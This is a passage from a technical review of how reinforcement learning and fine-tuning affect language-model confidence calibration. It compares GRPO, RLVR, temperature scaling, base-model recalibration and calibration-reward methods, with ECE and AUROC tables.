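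Confidence is again the concentration of next-token probabilities, and AUROC shows how well it predicted success before reasoning began. After reasoning, the researchers averaged it over each solution, kept the most confident 10% of solutions and took the most common answer among them. The table compares this with an ordinary majority vote over all the solutions:

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among most confident 10% |
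|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After GRPO, confidence measured before reasoning was misleading on all four test sets, with AUROC between 0.180 and 0.464. After reasoning, however, the GRPO version's confidence was the most useful of any version, and it was the only trained version that gained from the filter. Li and colleagues found that its confidence became informative only after it had committed to one line of reasoning. A developer who uses confidence to decide which problems to send to a stronger model would choose badly by measuring it before then.

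More than half of the 5.4-point gain after GRPO comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. That test has only 30 problems, which makes the overall gain less certain. The increase from 83.2% to 86.7% on the much larger MATH500 is firmer evidence. All four sets are mathematics, so the experiment does not show whether the pattern extends to other subjects. It also included no base model. Its concentration scores have no ECE because they are not probabilities of being right.

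### Overconfidence after GRPO

In other experiments with GRPO, confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even after reasoning. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics in the mode that does not write long chains of reasoning. On AIME 2024, its average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

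Ma and colleagues also report a version of ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition it cannot exceed ordinary ECE, but it does in their results, so they probably averaged over only the answers in those bins. If so, overconfidence in those bins increased while overall ECE fell.

The paper's token-based measure may partly reflect wording. The paper defines it as the product of the token probabilities in a response, but a 1,000-token solution with a probability of 99.9% on every token would score only 37%. The average of 0.88 suggests that the researchers adjusted for length, in which case more predictable phrasing would raise the score. Discrimination did not fall in every case. When the researchers trained the model on programming problems instead, AUROC rose on all three coding tests, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

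In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced one kind of overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3 4B to predict the probability that switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which, unlike a right-or-wrong reward, favors calibrated predictions. ECE was still 0.292 with GRPO, compared with 0.036 when they left out the division and 0.038 with PPO.

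For example, suppose the true probability is 80% and the model's two predictions are 80% and 90%. The reward for the 90% prediction is 0.118 higher if the effect occurs and 0.693 lower if it doesn't. On average it is 0.044 lower, so training should favor 80%. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into scores of +1 for the prediction with the higher reward and −1 for the other. The 90% prediction then scores +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of +0.6, so training favors it.

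This flaw arises only when outcomes vary between repetitions of the same question. A mathematics problem has one fixed answer, so the flaw can't explain the overconfidence that Ma and colleagues found. The PPO result does show that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated predictions when the reward depends on them.

### Starting from a base model

Papers on RLVR often use "Base" for whatever model the training started from. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues it is a chat model, and in *CALIBER* (2026) it is a checkpoint already trained to write confidence in the right format. Damani and colleagues started from a true base model, Qwen2.5 7B, and trained it using GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics problems.

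The table shows the ECE of stated confidence before and after training. The last row is from Wang and colleagues, who found that stated confidence barely changed with difficulty. They trained Qwen3 8B, which had already been post-trained, on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward.

| Starting model and training task | ECE on the training domain | ECE on other domains | Accuracy on other domains |
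|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 53.3% → 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 47.8% → 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.469 → 0.515 | 45.4% → 43.9% |

In all three experiments, ECE fell on the training domain and rose elsewhere. In the HotpotQA experiment, ECE and the Brier score after training were both 0.37 on HotpotQA and both 0.46 on the other tests, as they would be if the model stated 100% confidence after every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50. The base model's estimated average confidence was already about 93%, so training added about seven points everywhere. ECE still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose 23 points, but it rose on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so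 lower confidence would have been appropriate on many of them.

The 0.06 increase in ECE on other domains is no larger than the effect of changing the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the HotpotQA model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, the model's ECE on those tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39, slightly below the base model's 0.40. The base model's stated confidence also barely separated correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.54, so it contained little useful information for RLVR to remove.

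Base models are at their best when calibration is measured from their probabilities, and how this training affects those probabilities is harder to say. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3 from its base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and reports that first-token probabilities became sharper at every stage. But RLVR came after DPO, and it barely changed Tülu 3's ECE in Luo and colleagues' test on medical exam questions.

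The base model that training starts from is also miscalibrated when it reasons before answering. On mathematics it is underconfident, because its samples agree too rarely for how often they are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chat models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLVR, but does not rule it out.

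Some sharpening could therefore improve calibration on easy problems and worsen it on hard ones. Suppose that on easy problems, a base model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples and is right 98% of the time. If RLVR raises the share to 90% and accuracy stays the same, the gap between share and accuracy shrinks from 28 points to 8. On harder problems where the share and the accuracy are both 60%, raising the share to 85% without improving accuracy would open a gap of 25 points.

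Damani and colleagues did not measure agreement among samples before and after training, so we can't tell from their results which of these effects is larger. An experiment would separate the effect of training from that of reasoning if it sampled many answers to the same unfamiliar questions from Qwen2.5 7B Base and its RLVR version, each with and without reasoning.

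## Repairs and whether they carry over to new domains

A few remedies for overconfidence need no fitting, such as presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking whether it is right. Most others require developers to fit a temperature, a small added network or the model's own weights to a set of questions. A fitted remedy helps on unfamiliar tasks only if it also lowers calibration error on questions unlike those in that set.

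### One temperature on new questions

Fitting a temperature to labeled answers brings a model's average confidence close to its accuracy on those questions. Suppose a chat model is 90% confident on two sets of questions, but gets 70% of the first set and 40% of the second right. A temperature that lowers its confidence to 70% on both sets corrects the first but leaves the model 30 points overconfident on the second. One temperature can work for different sets of questions if post-training sharpened a calibrated base model's probabilities equally on each, as it may have done on Anthropic's three evaluations in 2022.

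Tan and colleagues tested transfer with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD. They fitted a temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others, where ECE was on average 0.089 higher than in domain. They attribute the increase to differences in accuracy between the datasets, as in the example above. The transferred temperatures probably still helped a lot. In the main results, average ECE across the four datasets was 0.384 without correction and 0.063 with a temperature fitted in domain. Adding 0.089 to the second figure gives about 0.15, less than half the original error.

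How well a fitted temperature carried over to new multiple-choice exam questions depended on the model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fitted a temperature to a mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenbookQA questions, then applied it to ARC-Challenge. The temperature removed 42% of the ECE in domain and 44% on ARC-Challenge for the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% and 74% for Vicuna 7B. It carried over less well for OLMo 2 7B, where it removed 57% in domain and 12% on ARC-Challenge, and for Mistral 7B, where it removed 60% and 25%.

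### Temperatures fitted to the base model

If fitting required no labels, a developer could fit a new temperature for each domain instead of relying on transfer. Luo and colleagues do this by using the base model as a reference. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), has four steps:

1. Give the base and chat models the same unlabeled multiple-choice questions.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same option.
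3. Find the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's on those questions.
4. Use that temperature for all the chat model's answers in the domain.

The second step matters because the base model's probabilities describe its own choice. If the chat model chooses A on a two-option question and the base model gives A only 30%, no temperature can bring the chat model's confidence in A below 50%. The closest match is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. Questions like this raise the fitted temperature and can make the chat model underconfident, especially if post-training has made it more accurate than its base model.

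On MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B's chat version from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for temperatures fitted to labeled answers. Across four chat models, average ECE ranged from 0.078 to 0.095 with DACA and from 0.084 to 0.097 with the label-fitted temperatures, which may have been less accurate because there were few validation questions per subject. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, so the experiment tests refitting rather than transfer.

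The base model can come from a different company. On MedMCQA, Luo and colleagues used three small open base models to recalibrate GPT-4o, whose ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The lowest figure came from the best-calibrated of the three, Gemma 3 12B. DACA also worked on TruthfulQA without answer options, using P(True) as the confidence. For the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B, ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.052.

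DACA takes little compute, since the base model only has to process the questions used for fitting, but it copies the base model's errors. A chat model matched to Llama 3.1 8B's base model on MMLU-ProX, for example, would probably be miscalibrated too. The method also assumes that a temperature fitted on questions where the two models agree suits questions where they disagree.

### Scoring answers with the base model

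BaseCal, the method from Tan and colleagues, uses the base model's confidence in each answer instead of rescaling the chat model's. In the simpler version, the base model scores the chat model's answers. This version had the lower ECE on the five datasets described earlier, but a developer has to keep two full models in memory and run both for every answer.

The second version replaces the full base model with a learned projection, the linear map between activations described earlier. Tan and colleagues trained it on activations that the two models produced for the same questions and chat-model answers. The base model's output layer turns the mapped activations into token probabilities. The chat model still writes its answers from its original activations, so answer quality does not change. Average ECE over three models and five datasets was 0.186 with the projection and 0.164 with the full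 base model.

On the four question-answering datasets, the projection's ECE for Llama differed by an average of only 0.0005 depending on whether the training questions came from the test dataset. Tan and colleagues present this as an advantage over temperature scaling, whose ECE rose by 0.089 when the temperature came from a different dataset. But the projection's average in-domain ECE was already 0.203, so its ECE on unseen datasets should be about 0.20, compared with roughly 0.15 for a transferred temperature. The projection's ECE barely changes because it reproduces the base model's confidence everywhere, including on hard questions where that confidence is too high. Its practical advantage is that it needs no labeled answers.

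A more flexible map, a three-layer network, gave mixed results. It lowered average ECE on three datasets from 0.138 to 0.123, but raised ECE for Llama on TriviaQA from 0.039 to 0.153. Both versions of BaseCal need access to model weights, which rules out most closed models. Tan and colleagues did not test long answers or complex reasoning, so the evidence for transfer covers only short factual questions.

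### Further training on exam questions

Developers can also train the chat model itself on labeled questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning, which in its basic form is ordinary training with log loss on the letter of the correct answer. The researchers used 3,000 questions from the same mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenbookQA for five epochs. Each cell gives ECE for the top answer, first on other questions from the mixture and then on ARC-Challenge:

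| Chat model | Original | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

On the in-domain mixture, fine-tuning gave every model a lower ECE than temperature scaling. On ARC-Challenge, a new dataset, temperature scaling did slightly better for Tülu and Vicuna, while fine-tuning did much better for OLMo 2 and Mistral. In-domain results can therefore be misleading. For example, Tülu's ECE on the mixture was about a fifth as high after fine-tuning as after temperature scaling, but the two methods did about equally well on ARC-Challenge.

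Some of the improvement on ARC-Challenge comes from higher accuracy. Vicuna's accuracy rose from 52% to 62%, enough to explain its entire drop in ECE. The other three models gained two to five points, which could explain between a third and two fifths of their drops.

ARC-Challenge is a weak test of transfer because it resembles OpenbookQA, which is part of the training mixture. Both ask school-level science questions with lettered options. The results therefore don't show whether the repair would work on a different task or answer format.

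A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This makes calibration worse, so the researchers added a penalty. They sort the questions into bins by confidence, and the penalty pushes confidence in each bin towards the accuracy measured there. Tülu's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on the mixture but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets. ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.081, worse than with the basic version. The penalty cannot replace training on answers, because when the researchers used it alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

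Neither version made the models much worse as assistants. When GPT-4 compared replies from the basic fine-tuned models and the originals, it chose the fine-tuned model's reply in 46% to 62% of cases, depending on the model.

### Reward models that penalize misplaced confidence

Leng and colleagues tried to prevent stated overconfidence during RLHF instead of correcting it afterwards. In PPO-M, they retrain the reward model on good and bad responses, showing each response once with a high confidence score and once with a low one. The reward model learns to give a good response a higher reward when its confidence score is high, and a bad response a higher reward when its confidence score is low.

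PPO-C keeps the original reward model and changes the calculation. It first removes the confidence number from the response and scores the rest, giving r. It then compares r with m, a running average of past scores, and sets the reward to

r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 1 and m is 0.4, stating 100% earns 1.6 and stating 0% earns 0.4. For a response that scores below the average, low confidence earns more.

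This reward is linear in s, so the best choice of s is always 0% or 100%. It also compares a response with the average score of past responses, not with a correct answer. PPO-C can therefore teach a model to be less confident in poor responses, but it gives the model no incentive to state the actual probability of being right.

PPO-M and PPO-C both used general prompts without labeled answers, so all six test sets were new tasks unless the prompts included them. When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning first, its average ECE was 0.411 with ordinary PPO, 0.375 with PPO-M and 0.334 with PPO-C. Average AUROC hardly changed, at 0.545, 0.556 and 0.542 respectively.

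PPO-C seems to have lowered average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, by 4 to 12 points on every test compared with ordinary PPO. This was enough to cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.173 to 0.046, but on GSM8K the model still stated about 91% confidence while getting 10% of the problems right.

PPO-M and PPO-C reduced helpfulness only slightly, if at all. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, respectively. For Mistral 7B, PPO-C scored slightly higher than ordinary PPO on both benchmarks.

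### Scoring rules as rewards

A reward can also be designed so that honest probabilities earn the most. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Its expected reward is −0.8 if it states 100% confidence and 0.01 if it states 10%. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

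This formula doesn't work with every scoring rule. If log loss replaced the squared error, a model that reported 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193, on average. It would get a higher score, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

In the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with RLVR, and with two separate predictors of whether the RLVR model was right, a linear probe and a second fine-tuned model. The other tests were six datasets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science:

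| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR with second model | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

All three repairs looked good on HotpotQA, but most of the probe's benefit disappeared on the other tests. RLCR did best on those tests, with an ECE about half the base model's 0.40 but seven times its own in-domain value. When trained on mathematics instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 in domain and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR.

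RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR. The HotpotQA version scored 0.9 points lower in domain and 2.3 points higher on the other tests, while the mathematics version scored 0.2 points lower in domain and 1.6 points lower on the other tests. A short round of SFT before the mathematics training further reduced ECE on other subjects, to 0.18, but it also reduced accuracy there from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%.

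The larger drawback is that RLCR's replies are longer, averaging 249 tokens per question on HotpotQA compared with 92 for RLVR. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, it used 113 tokens, and its ECE rose only to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. The same analysis helped the RLVR model much less, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested five rewards of this general kind, including RLCR, by training Qwen3 8B on mathematics. They measured the results on eight mathematical and eight general datasets. The last two columns show the results when they added a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning:

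| Reward | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general | Mathematics, with CalibSFT | General, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.104 | 0.173 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.185 | 0.189 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.480 | 0.144 | 0.174 |

Without CalibSFT, DCPO and RLCR were the two best methods on mathematics but did worse than ReDoubt and CoCA on general questions. Choosing a method by its in-domain ECE would therefore have been a mistake here. C3RL did not improve on the starting model's 0.469 on general questions.

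Wang and colleagues trace part of the remaining error to the narrow range of numbers that models output before training. Reinforcement learning changes a model's tendency to output a number in proportion to how often the model already outputs it. If a model outputs "30%" in only one of 1,000 replies, training hardly makes it more likely, even where it would earn the highest reward.

CalibSFT first widens the range. It samples 50 answers to each question and sets the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all its answers is still 60%. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns confidence from all of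 them but reasoning only from the correct ones.

On general questions, all five methods had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19 when combined with CalibSFT, and accuracy rose by one to two points. CalibSFT alone was less useful. It lowered ECE on these questions to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had become less confident, but its confidence was no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

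### Training the confidence number directly

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a scoring rule without reinforcement learning. The chat model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The researchers then read the probability that the model gives to each confidence number from 0 to 100. The loss is the probability-weighted average of the numbers' squared errors. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "20" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.656. Shifting probability from "90" to "20" lowers the loss. Because the loss covers every number at once, training does not depend on which number the model writes, though the probabilities of rarely used numbers still change slowly.

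They trained three chat models on HotpotQA. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence before and after:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |
| GSM8K | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
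| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no questions) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |

ECE fell on every new dataset, but some of the changes were tiny. Llama appears to have learned more than just to lower its average confidence. It was right on 33% of HotpotQA questions and 79% of GSM8K problems, so a model that had learned to always say "33%" would have an ECE of about 0.45 on GSM8K. Llama's average AUROC over the five tests also rose, from 0.592 to 0.674.

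When the researchers trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its ECE was 0.075 on GSM8K and 0.231 on HotpotQA, both well below the untrained chat model's figures. The repair therefore transferred in both directions between trivia-style questions and mathematics, but it worked best on the task used for training.

Some evidence suggests that repairs also carry over to a new answer format. After training Llama to give its confidence as a percentage, Li and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. The average AUROC of these ratings was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original chat model.

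Training took about four minutes on four GPUs and needed only 2,000 questions, but these had to have known answers. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on every test, by 0.4 points on TruthfulQA and up to 4.4 on StrategyQA. Ministral lost 5.7 points on StrategyQA but gained 5.4 on TruthfulQA.
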